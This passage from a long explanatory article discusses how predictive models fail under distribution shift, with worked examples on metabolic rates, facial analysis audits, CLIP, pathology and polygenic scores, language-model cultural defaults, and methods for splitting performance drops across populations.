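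The weighted method also responds to a lack of overlap. It treats the new person's error as unknown and gives it that person's weight. Someone at x = −1 has a weight of about 400, while the weights of 1,000 held-out athletes add up to about 1,000. The unknown error therefore carries well over 10% of the total weight, and the method returns an infinite range. This is appropriate because hardly any athletes resemble this person.

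### Why a pure concept shift stays hidden

Suppose the members of a gym have the same distribution of x as the athletes, N(3, 1), but their outcome is x² + 10 instead of x². A two-sample test on x finds no difference. All the importance weights are 1, so the estimated mean squared error is 2, but the true error is 102. The conformal range is still ±1.7, and it never contains the true value.

No method could do better with the same data, because the training examples and the gym's inputs would look exactly the same if the gym's outcomes followed x². Any calculation must therefore give the same answer in both cases, though the correct answers differ. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that their assumption of an unchanged P(Y|X) is "not directly testable from observable data". Measuring outcomes would quickly distinguish the two cases, however. If the gym measured ten members, the prediction errors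 would average about 10, with a standard error of less than 0.5.

### Results for subgroups and the rules for medical AI

A model that works well on average in a new population can still fail for some of the people in it. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products for reading medical images. Only 77 gave results by sex, age or race along with the number of patients in each group, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report such results.

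Walston and colleagues show that a product can have high overall sensitivity and still miss many cases in one group. If it detects 84% of cases overall and women make up 47% of the patients with the disease, it could be detecting as few as 66% of the cases in women. If a group makes up 14% of those patients, the product could miss every case in that group and still detect 86% overall. Many studies are too small to rule this out. At a tuberculosis rate of 10%, a study would need about 1,400 patients of each sex to estimate sensitivity properly for both, and 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small.

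*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the products it covered, all approved in Japan, came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a researcher said that a third of the radiology trials of AI devices cleared in the United States excluded pregnant women, and nearly all excluded children.

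The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers test a device on data that represent the intended patients, and its January 2025 draft guidance also recommended reporting results for subgroups. The EU's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people and places the systems are meant for. A 2026 amendment postponed this requirement to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Walston and colleagues warn that approval in either jurisdiction shows that a product works for its intended use, but not that it is safe for every group of patients.

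## Training on a wider population

The EU's rule on representative data reflects the idea that if a model fails on people unlike those in its training data, the developer can add data from such people. Once the data cover everyone, deployment no longer involves a new population.

Training on a wider population has several advantages. A broad sample provides the overlap that reweighting requires and the many different training populations that methods searching for stable causes need. The developer also doesn't have to guess which part of the joint distribution will change. Sometimes it is the only remedy that works. No reanalysis of Watson's college athletes could have corrected the age coefficient in her equation, but adding a few dozen women in their sixties probably would have. Genetics has a similar gap. allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* explains that most genomic research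 has relied on people of European ancestry, so tools that predict disease risk from DNA can be less accurate for African populations.

In the x² example, suppose the analyst adds as many members of the public, N(1, 1), as there are athletes. The best straight line for the combined sample is 4x − 2. Its mean squared error on the public is 6, compared with 34 for the athletes' line, but the error on the athletes rises from 2 to 6. A model flexible enough to follow a curve would fit both groups. The analyst wouldn't need to know the right form beforehand, because it could be learned from a sample that covers the whole range. The case for wider data is therefore strongest for large, flexible models.

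### Faces missing from the data

Facial analysis software is a well-known example. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, sorted by skin type on a six-point scale dermatologists use. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

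The usual test sets would have hidden this. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two, in which lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects, and darker-skinned women only 4.4% and 7.4%. A product that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and nobody else would be 98.5% accurate on the first set.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. A follow-up in August 2018 tested the new versions on the same photographs. The gap in this table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

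| | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate with every product, but their rate had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men had hardly changed. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women that same month, so general progress in the industry does not fully explain the improvement. The auditors had not released their photographs, so the companies probably had not fitted their software to them.

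Microsoft and IBM both said they had broadened their training data. They also changed the software, so the audit results are consistent with the coverage view but can't show how much of the improvement came from the data. Buolamwini and Gebru had measured the make-up of public test sets, not of the companies' training sets, which were private. The results are also dated, since IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender classification.

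### What made CLIP robust

Researchers have examined the cause more closely for CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Earlier networks typically learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. It classifies an image by finding the description, such as "a photo of a dog", that best matches it.

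Alec Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet that was equally accurate on ImageNet images. Any difference between the two on new images therefore could not be due to one being more accurate in general.

| Test images | ImageNet network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76% | 76% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 33% | 72% |
| Sketches | 25% | 60% |
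| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 38% | 89% |

CLIP differed from the earlier networks in several ways at once. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for its robustness: the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of language in training, the use of language when classifying, and the loss function. To separate language from diversity, they recovered the original captions of over 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on them. It was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They concluded that the diversity of the training images explained nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

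Diverse web data did not make CLIP robust mainly by supplying near-copies of the test images, even though the web contains many sketches. In a paper presented in 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how closely the test images resembled their nearest neighbours in ImageNet, then removed images from a large web collection until the nearest neighbours there were no closer. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some test sets but was still far more robust than ImageNet networks.

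In their next paper, later in 2024, they removed whole styles from the training data instead. When trained only on natural photographs, CLIP did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and lost a large part of its original advantage. Together, the two papers suggest that a model needs some training examples of the same kind as the cases it will meet, but not near-copies of them. If the same holds for people, a model trained only on athletes won't work well for the public, however varied the athletes are, but one trained on a sample with a reasonable number of ordinary people might, even if nobody in the sample closely resembles a particular new user.

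### When the inputs don't reveal the difference

A network can learn to treat sketches and photographs differently because they look different. But people who need different predictions sometimes have the same values for every input the model receives.

Suppose a training set contains two groups: the outcome is 10 for everyone in the first, which makes up 90% of the data, and 20 for everyone in the second. If no input distinguishes the groups, the model that minimises squared error predicts the average for everyone, which is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. Although both groups are in the data, the prediction is wrong by 1 for the larger group and by 9 for the smaller one. Collecting ten times as many people in the same proportions would not change these errors. Balancing the groups would move the prediction to 15, with an error of 5 for everyone. Adding an input that records each person's group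 would remove the error.

An imperfect clue to group membership helps less than one might expect. Suppose an input indicates the right group for 90% of the people in each group. Because the first group is so much larger, only half of the people marked as belonging to the second group are in it. The model therefore predicts 15 for the people marked that way and about 10.1 for everyone else. The average error in the second group falls from 9 to 5.5.

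Balci and colleagues measured the metabolic rates of 45 men, some athletes and some sedentary. An equation fitted to all 45 using weight, height and age would predict roughly 1,754 kcal a day for a man of average size, which is about 100 kcal too low for the athletes and 126 kcal too high for the sedentary men. Adding fat-free mass to the equation would improve its predictions more than adding a thousand men from either group to the data.

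Data from a wider population can fix a failure to extrapolate, but if P(Y|X) differs between groups, pooling their data only averages over the difference. The quality of the inputs matters as well as their number. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings suit lighter skin. If a photograph is too dark to show the features of a face, adding more such photographs to the training set can't recover them.

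### When distant data make things worse

Adding data from another population can reduce accuracy even in the population the developer cares about. For example, a gym might want to estimate its members' average metabolic rate. It has measured 20 members, and individual rates have a standard deviation of 150 kcal, so the average has a standard error of about 34 kcal. The gym could add measurements of 80 athletes of the same body size. If the athletes' true average is only 20 kcal higher, the pooled average is about 16 kcal too high, but it is precise enough that its typical error falls to 22 kcal. If the athletes' true average is 200 kcal higher, the pooled average is about 160 kcal too high, which far outweighs the gain in precision.

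With m local people and N people from elsewhere, and the same SD in both groups, pooling helps only if

true gap between the groups < SD × √(1/m + 1/N)

Here the limit is 150 × √(1/20 + 1/80), or 37.5 kcal. If the gym had results from 500 members instead of 20, including the 80 athletes would do harm once the gap exceeded about 18 kcal. Distant data are therefore most useful to a developer with very little local data. A model with a separate term for each group avoids the problem because it can learn from the athletes' data how weight affects the rate without adopting their average.

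Pooling can also create misleading correlations for large networks to learn, like the one between hospital and pneumonia in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. In 2023 Rhys Compton and colleagues measured how often this does harm, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. In 43% of the settings they tried, a network trained on two hospitals was less accurate for the worst-served group across those hospitals than a network trained on just one. This happened even though adding the second hospital made the training data more like the test data.

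CLIP has shown a milder version of the problem. In 2022 Thao Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on images from six web sources, alone and in combination. No source was best for every kind of new image, and models trained on a mix of sources tended to perform between the models trained on each source alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a model on a well-chosen quarter of a web collection and found it as robust as a model trained on the full collection. A developer who can afford only one more round of data collection should probably work out which people are missing before deciding how many to add.

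### Models trained on artificial populations

Nobody has a web-sized collection of data to add to a table of a few hundred patients. Tabular foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks) learn from artificial tables instead. The best known is TabPFN, from researchers in Freiburg. It learned from millions of synthetic datasets, each generated from a random diagram of causes and effects. A user gives it a table of people with known outcomes, along with the inputs for new people, and it returns predictions in one step without refitting.

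Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, added shift to the synthetic data. In their tables, some causal links change in strength over time, and a second random model determines how. After training on many such tables, the model can look for a trend in a real one and extend it to later years. On 18 datasets, its accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternative, and its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.786.

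This widens the training data by covering many kinds of change rather than many kinds of people. But 8 of the 18 datasets were synthetic, and all the shifts were over time. Years come in order, so a model can project a trend from 2018 to 2022 onto 2023. Hospitals have no such order, so good results on drift over time don't imply that the model could predict how a new hospital will differ.

The tables that tabular models can handle have grown quickly. The version of TabPFN published in *Nature* in January 2025 handles up to 10,000 rows, and the one its developers released that November handles up to 50,000. More rows let a user include more hospitals, but the model still needs some input that shows how the hospitals differ.

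### Adding context about the new population

A language model might provide such an input, because its training text contains much information about places and people that a table leaves out. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on US census survey data. They turned each person's row into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small neural network then predicted the outcome from the embedding. They trained the network on one state and tested it on another, for 2,550 pairs of states and three outcomes, or 7,650 shifts in all.

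The table shows how often their method came first, counting only the pairs where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one percentage point. For the last column, they also adjusted the small network using 32 people from the new state whose outcomes were known.

| Outcome | Embeddings alone | With 32 local outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
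| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The embeddings helped a lot for two outcomes but not reliably for the third. For health insurance, using data from the 32 local people raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest pairs. The gain was larger where the relation between inputs and outcome had changed more.

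Zeng and colleagues also added a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia. With the local adjustment, this raised the F1 score for health insurance by another 1.4 points on average. The gain may be small because a network trained on a single state has the same description for every person, so it can't learn what a different description implies until it has data from another state. Training on many states, each with its own description, would be a fairer test of whether context can replace local data.

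The method needs more than 32 local outcomes, because it used another 32 to choose the network's settings, even in the version without adjustment. A total of 64 is still modest for a hospital or a gym. The comparison with other models is dated. Zeng and colleagues gave the original TabPFN only 1,024 of the 20,000 available rows from the training state, and current versions could take all of them. The language model that produced the embeddings is also old.

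### Gaps between patients in pathology models

Pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, has adopted foundation models quickly. According to the review *Pathology Foundation Models*, more than 80% of the patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, the most widely used public collection of slides, are of European ancestry. In April 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported that standard models performed differently across demographic groups and that larger foundation models partly reduced the differences (*Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*).

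More recent work shows that gaps remain. In December 2025, Shih-Yen Lin, Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues published tests of four pathology models on slides of 20 cancer types from many institutions. According to Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, accuracy differed between patient groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble telling apart types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

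Unequal numbers of slides were one cause of the gaps, as the coverage view would predict, but some gaps appeared even where the groups had contributed similar numbers. The researchers trace these partly to differences in how common each cancer is, and partly to mutations that the models seem to detect from the tissue and use as a sign of the cancer type. That shortcut fails in patients whose cancers seldom carry the mutation. Adding more slides from those patients might make the models rely on it less, but wouldn't necessarily stop them from using it if it still worked for most patients.

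The researchers therefore changed the training method and not just the data. Their method, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning to train a model to separate slides from different cancers and ignore differences between demographic groups. It reduced the gaps by about 88%, but a gap can shrink because accuracy rises for one group or because it falls for another, and only a rise helps patients. The team is now working with institutions in other countries to look for bias where patients and laboratory practices differ.

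Whether a model should ignore a person's group, as in FAIR-Path, or use it, as in the example with outcomes of 10 and 20, depends on the disease. Information about the group is only a distraction if a cancer looks the same in every group, but if the cancer looks different, a model that ignores the group will average over the difference.

Differences between laboratories can cause as much trouble as differences between patients. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites work showing that many pathology models represent a hospital's staining practices more strongly than the type of tissue or cancer. In brain imaging, *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar results across age, sex and race, but gaps between makes of scanner for two common types of scan. Most of the training images came from Siemens machines.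 This is good evidence for the coverage view, and it shows that a sample with a broad range of patients can still have a narrow range of equipment. Similar results across each characteristic taken separately can also hide a problem. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes that the gaps in foundation models for chest X-rays can be larger for combinations of characteristics, as with Black women.

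### Whose views language models reflect

Large language models come closest to being trained on everyone, since their developers use much of the public web. But people don't contribute equally to the web, and a user's question often leaves out who is asking. If someone asks how to rent a flat without naming a country, the model has to assume one. This is the pooling problem again, except that a language model usually gives a likely answer instead of an average. If the outcome is 10 for the larger group and 20 for the smaller one, it would mostly answer 10, which is worse for the smaller group than a prediction of 11.

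Studies of earlier models found such defaults. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions about values with surveys from over a hundred countries and territories. By default the answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models which country to answer for, the three newest models' answers matched the surveys more closely for 71% to 81% of countries. These models already had the information but needed an input that told them to use it. Models can also lack the knowledge. In 2024 Mazda Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models for national statistics and found error rates about 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the figures don't describe current ones.

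In a 2025 study, Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 language models. Developers usually teach a model what people want by asking raters to choose between several of its answers. If all the answers express similar values, a rater with different values has nothing suitable to choose, so recruiting raters from more countries captures little of their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues instead generated deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons between them.

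Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 3,362 survey questions, with the answers broken down by population group, and told the models which group's answers to predict. This reduced the difference between predicted and real answers by up to 46%, and the improvement extended to surveys and groups that were not in the training data.

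## Does the relation between inputs and outcome hold across populations?

A developer's options in a new population depend largely on whether P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes among people with the same inputs, is the same there. If it is, reweighting the old sample may be enough, or the developer can add data from the kinds of people the sample lacks. If it differs, the developer needs outcome data from the new population, better inputs or knowledge of the causes.

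The direct way to test whether the relation holds is to compare the outcomes of people who have the same inputs but belong to different populations. Looking at inputs alone isn't enough, as the gym with the outcome x² + 10 showed. Balci and colleagues came close to this test by comparing athletes with sedentary men of similar age and size, but few pairs of populations match that well.

### Splitting a drop in performance

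*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) extends the comparison to populations that only partly overlap. The method requires people with known outcomes from both populations, but fewer from the deployment population than training a new model would require.

Suppose a model predicts whether a person will get injured in the next year. Its developer trained it on club athletes, none over 60, and a gym now uses it to make predictions for its members.

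| | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of athletes, p | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of gym members, q | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Error rate among athletes | 10% | 20% | unknown |
| Error rate among gym members | 14% | 26% | 38% |

The model is wrong about 14% of the athletes and 26% of the gym's members. To split this 12-point difference, Cai and colleagues define a shared mix of people, in which a kind of person is common only if both populations have many of them:

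s(x) is proportional to p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The formula gives 0.2 for each of the two younger groups and 0 for the oldest, so the shared mix is half under-40s and half people aged 40 to 59. The analyst then moves from the athletes to the gym's members in three steps:

| Mix of ages | Error rates from | Average error | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' | Athletes | 14% | |
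| Shared | Athletes | 15% | More people of a kind the model already found hard |
| Shared | Gym members | 20% | Different outcomes for people with the same inputs |
| Gym's | Gym members | 26% | People who are rare or absent among the athletes |

The changes of 1, 5 and 6 points add up to 12. Only the 5 points measure a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, because only that step compares the two populations while keeping the mix of people fixed.

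When there are too many inputs to list every kind of person in a table, the analyst trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are the same size, each athlete's weight is the estimated probability that someone with the same inputs is a gym member, and each gym member's weight is the estimated probability that someone with the same inputs is an athlete. Unlike importance weights, these weights can't exceed 1, so a few unusual people are less likely to dominate the result.

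In the x² example, the line fitted to athletes has a mean squared error 32 units higher on the public than on athletes. About 1.5 units of the increase come from moving from athletes to the shared mix, and about 30.5 come from people who are rare among athletes. None comes from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. At the gym where the outcome is x² + 10, the whole increase in error comes from a change in that relation.

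Each result suggests a different remedy, and Cai and colleagues tried several on US census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving education out of the inputs. The model was correct for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs, still using only West Virginia data for training, raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

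When a model trained only on people aged 25 or younger was tested on the general population, most of the drop in accuracy came from people unlike those in the sample. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training sample included all ages but had too many young people, a larger part of the drop came from kinds of people who were in the sample but were more common in the general population. In that case, reweighting the sample was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

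The method measures changes in the model's error, which are not quite the same as changes in the relation. If the error rises for some people and falls for others, these changes can cancel out. A large change in error also doesn't prove that a better model is possible. If the true risk of injury for people with certain inputs rises from 10% to 40%, the best yes-or-no prediction for them is still "no", but it is wrong four times as often.

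### Census and traffic data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to WhyShift, a collection of five datasets. Three come from US census surveys, and their outcomes are income, change of address and public health insurance, which Zeng and colleagues later used too. The other two record whether a road accident was severe and whether a taxi ride lasted at least half an hour. Most comparisons are between US states. The table shows seven pairs that Liu and colleagues chose to represent a wide range of shifts, with the results for their best model based on decision trees.

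| Outcome | Trained on | Tested on | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
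| Income | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

None of the natural pairs differed only in the distribution of inputs, so Liu and colleagues created the last pair by sampling different ages from one state. The relation between inputs and outcome also changed little in New York over seven years, but it did change over time for heart surgery patients.

The paper reports that a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for more than half of the performance drop in most of the 169 pairs. It gives the share as 87.2%, but its introduction says 80%. It is also unclear which pairs were counted, because the paper describes 169 both as the number of pairs in the seven settings and as the number with a drop of more than 8 points, yet the New York pair lost only 6.4 points.

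The relation was more stable between demographic groups. Liu and colleagues used five datasets that researchers often use to compare such groups. In each, they trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The model's error rate was close to that of the best model for the smaller group. At least for these outcomes, a model seems to transfer better between sexes and races than between distant places.

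To find out why the income model failed in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose predicted incomes differed most between a model trained there and one trained in California. These were mainly college graduates in fields such as management, law and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same input made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a variable that improves a model in one place may be useless in another. They present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

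Adding 250 Puerto Ricans to the Californian training data improved accuracy more when they came from the group with the largest differences than when they were chosen at random.

Liu and colleagues mainly criticize existing methods because researchers have mostly tested them on shifts in the inputs, and the findings don't carry over when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For the artificial age shift, a model's accuracy in the training population predicted its accuracy in deployment well, with an R² of 0.84. For the five pairs in which a change in the relation accounted for most of the drop in performance, R² was between 0.04 and 0.51, and the ranking of methods varied from pair to pair. An analyst who chooses the most accurate model in the training population therefore can't count on it being the most accurate in deployment. Liu and colleagues recommend finding out what changed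 and collecting suitable data before choosing an algorithm.

All this evidence comes from economics and transport, so the results may not hold for medical outcomes. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers a wider range of fields, with 15 tasks that include health care and education.

### Outcomes that are visible in the input

Researchers who work on images often assume that only the inputs shift. Liu and colleagues explain why this is more reasonable for images than for tables. People label a photograph "dog" by looking at it, so the photograph contains nearly everything that determines the label, and the label stays the same if the dog is in an unusual setting. A census table leaves out many things that affect a person's income, including local wages and language. The argument depends on people labeling images consistently, and it is weaker if they make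 many mistakes.

Whether the relation holds across populations probably depends on whether the outcome can be read from the input alone, rather than on whether the input is an image or a table. An X-ray can show whether a bone is broken, but whether the patient will be alive in five years also depends on their treatment, age and income. The relation between X-rays and survival could therefore change from one population to another, just as the relation between the columns of a table and income can.

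Even when the raw images determine the labels, the features a network computes from them may not determine them. Cai and colleagues examined networks that classify land use from satellite photographs, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. With ordinary training, most of the drop in accuracy came from shifts in the features. DANN, which aligns the features of the two populations, reduced that part of the drop but increased the part due to changes in the relation between features and labels, so overall accuracy did not improve. Zhao and colleagues had predicted this risk from theory.

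### Hidden confounding

A confounder is something that affects both the inputs and the outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that many real shifts are due to confounders that nobody recorded. If U is such a variable, then

P(Y|X) = sum over u of P(u|X) × P(Y|X, u)

P(Y|X, u) can be the same in every population while P(Y|X) differs, as with fat-free mass in the metabolic-rate equations. A change in the distribution of U can also alter P(X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) at the same time, in which case neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

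For example, suppose that each weekly hour of training adds 1 point to a fitness score and each year of age subtracts 0.8 points, but the clubs don't record age. Suppose also that age and training hours are unrelated within each club.

| Club | Average age | Average hours | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | 53 |
| B | 40 | 6 | 48 |
| C | 50 | 9 | 43 |

Within each club, people who train more are fitter. But if training hours vary little within clubs, a line fitted to all the members together slopes downwards by about 1.7 points an hour, because the clubs that train more have older members. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues produced a similar reversal in simulated data. Ordinary regression gave the wrong slope, and so did methods designed to work on new populations, including IRM and group DRO.

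Their remedy is to let the model learn relations specific to each population instead of only those that hold everywhere. In the example, the analyst could add each club's average hours as an input. The model would then learn that fitness rises by 1 point for each hour a person trains above the club's average, and that clubs with higher average hours have lower average fitness. At a club whose members average 60 years and 12 hours, it would correctly predict an average fitness of 38. But at a club of 30-year-olds who also average 12 hours, it would still predict 38, although the true average would be 62. Adding club averages helps only while they still indicate age. Reddy and colleagues find that variables closely related to the confounder can improve predictions further. In this example, recording age itself would solve the problem.

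Hidden confounding plausibly explains much of what Liu and colleagues found, but a missing variable can also change P(Y|X) without affecting the inputs. Better surgery, for example, can lower heart patients' death rate without changing their age or medical history. In practice, an analyst needs to know whether the missing variable can be measured, whether or not it is a confounder.

### Polygenic scores

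A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of diabetes, from a person's DNA. Researchers find genetic variants associated with the trait in a large sample, weight each one, and add up the weights of the variants a person carries. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*, an article on the language of clinical genetics, reports that 95.2% of participants in the studies behind such scores were "European" as of February 2023. It also cites a 2019 study of 17 body and blood measurements by Martin and colleagues, which found that prediction accuracy was 4.9 times lower in African populations and 2.5 times lower in East Asian populations than in European ones.

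Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, studied individuals instead of broad groups. They trained polygenic scores for 84 traits on 371,018 people in the UK Biobank labelled as white British, and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They summarised each patient's DNA in 20 numbers and used these to calculate the patient's distance from the centre of the training sample. The correlation between distance and accuracy, averaged over the traits, was −0.95. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. The scores were about as accurate for the most distant patients of European ancestry as for the closest Hispanic patients.

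The correlation of −0.95 is less striking than it looks, because Ding and colleagues calculated accuracy from a formula that itself depends heavily on genetic distance. They had to calculate it because nobody can observe the accuracy of a score for a single person. The formula also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so true accuracy could be lower still. But accuracy can fall steeply even when that assumption is true. In simulations where it was, accuracy was four times as high for the genetically closest tenth of people as for the most distant tenth.

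One reason is that most variants in a score are markers, which don't affect the trait themselves but tend to be inherited along with a nearby variant that does. Suppose the correlation between a marker and the causal variant is 0.9 in the training population and 0.4 in another. If the causal variant is equally common and has the same effect in both, the marker accounts for about a fifth as much of the variation in the second population (0.4²/0.9² ≈ 0.2). The marker's relation to the trait has changed even though the causal variant's has not. This is the missing-variable problem again, and using the causal variant as the input would remove it.

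Populations also differ in how common each variant is. If two variants have the same effect, one with a frequency of 50% contributes about five times as much variation as one with a frequency of 5%. A variant that is common in Africa but rare in Europe may be missing from a score developed in Europeans.

In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimated that these two kinds of difference explain 70% to 80% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. Both the inputs and the relation between markers and traits therefore changed, while the effects of the causal variants may have stayed much the same. The remaining 20% to 30% may come from variants whose effects depend on the environment or on other genes, and from differences in how studies measure a trait.

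More recent work on smoking and other substance use found even larger losses for people of African ancestry. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports that scores from European samples explained on average 3.8% as much variance in people of African ancestry as in Europeans, 22.5% as much in East Asians and 36.0% as much in people of American ancestries (a label geneticists use mainly for Latin Americans). Even among Europeans, no score explained more than 11% of the variance.

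"African ancestry" is too broad a category for predicting where a polygenic score will work. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* reports that accuracy differs as much among populations from different parts of Africa as among continental groups outside Africa. A developer who adds participants from one African country cannot assume that the score will work in the others.

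Scores can also mislead researchers who compare group averages. Ding and colleagues found that the scores themselves rose or fell with genetic distance for 82 of the 84 traits. For 30 traits, the score and the measured trait changed in opposite directions.

### Schizophrenia trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. They used five international trials with 1,513 patients, who received either an antipsychotic or a placebo. The models had 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

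| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 in this study occurs within the trials and is due to overfitting, which testing on held-out patients reveals. Only the fall from 0.60 to 0.54 can reflect differences between trials. People often cite the study as an example of models that work well in one trial and fail in others, but the models captured only a weak relation between inputs and outcome even within a trial, and most of it disappeared in other trials.

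Differences in measurement probably do not explain the failure. All five trials used the same symptom scale, recorded outcomes at four weeks and collected similar baseline data, although clinicians in different trials may have rated symptoms differently. The inputs did change, because one trial enrolled teenagers, another older adults and a third people in their first episode of illness. Yet the models did little better when they were trained and tested on the most similar trials, so differences in the recorded inputs are probably not the whole explanation.

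That suggests the relation between inputs and outcome changed, and Chekroud and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The trials tested different drugs and may have recruited patients differently. They also lacked data on patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in earlier research. A variable such as the drug company's recruitment policy is the same for everyone in a trial, so no model trained on that trial alone can learn its effect. Training on four trials could reveal such effects, but four is a very small sample.

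The study doesn't split the drop into parts, as Cai and colleagues' method would, so it can't show how much came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off for predicting remission. The remission rate ranged from 24% to 47% across trials, and a model whose probabilities are too high or too low for everyone can score close to 0.50 even if it ranks patients correctly. But Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern with other definitions of the outcome and with a more flexible type of model.

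### Where athletes and the public don't overlap

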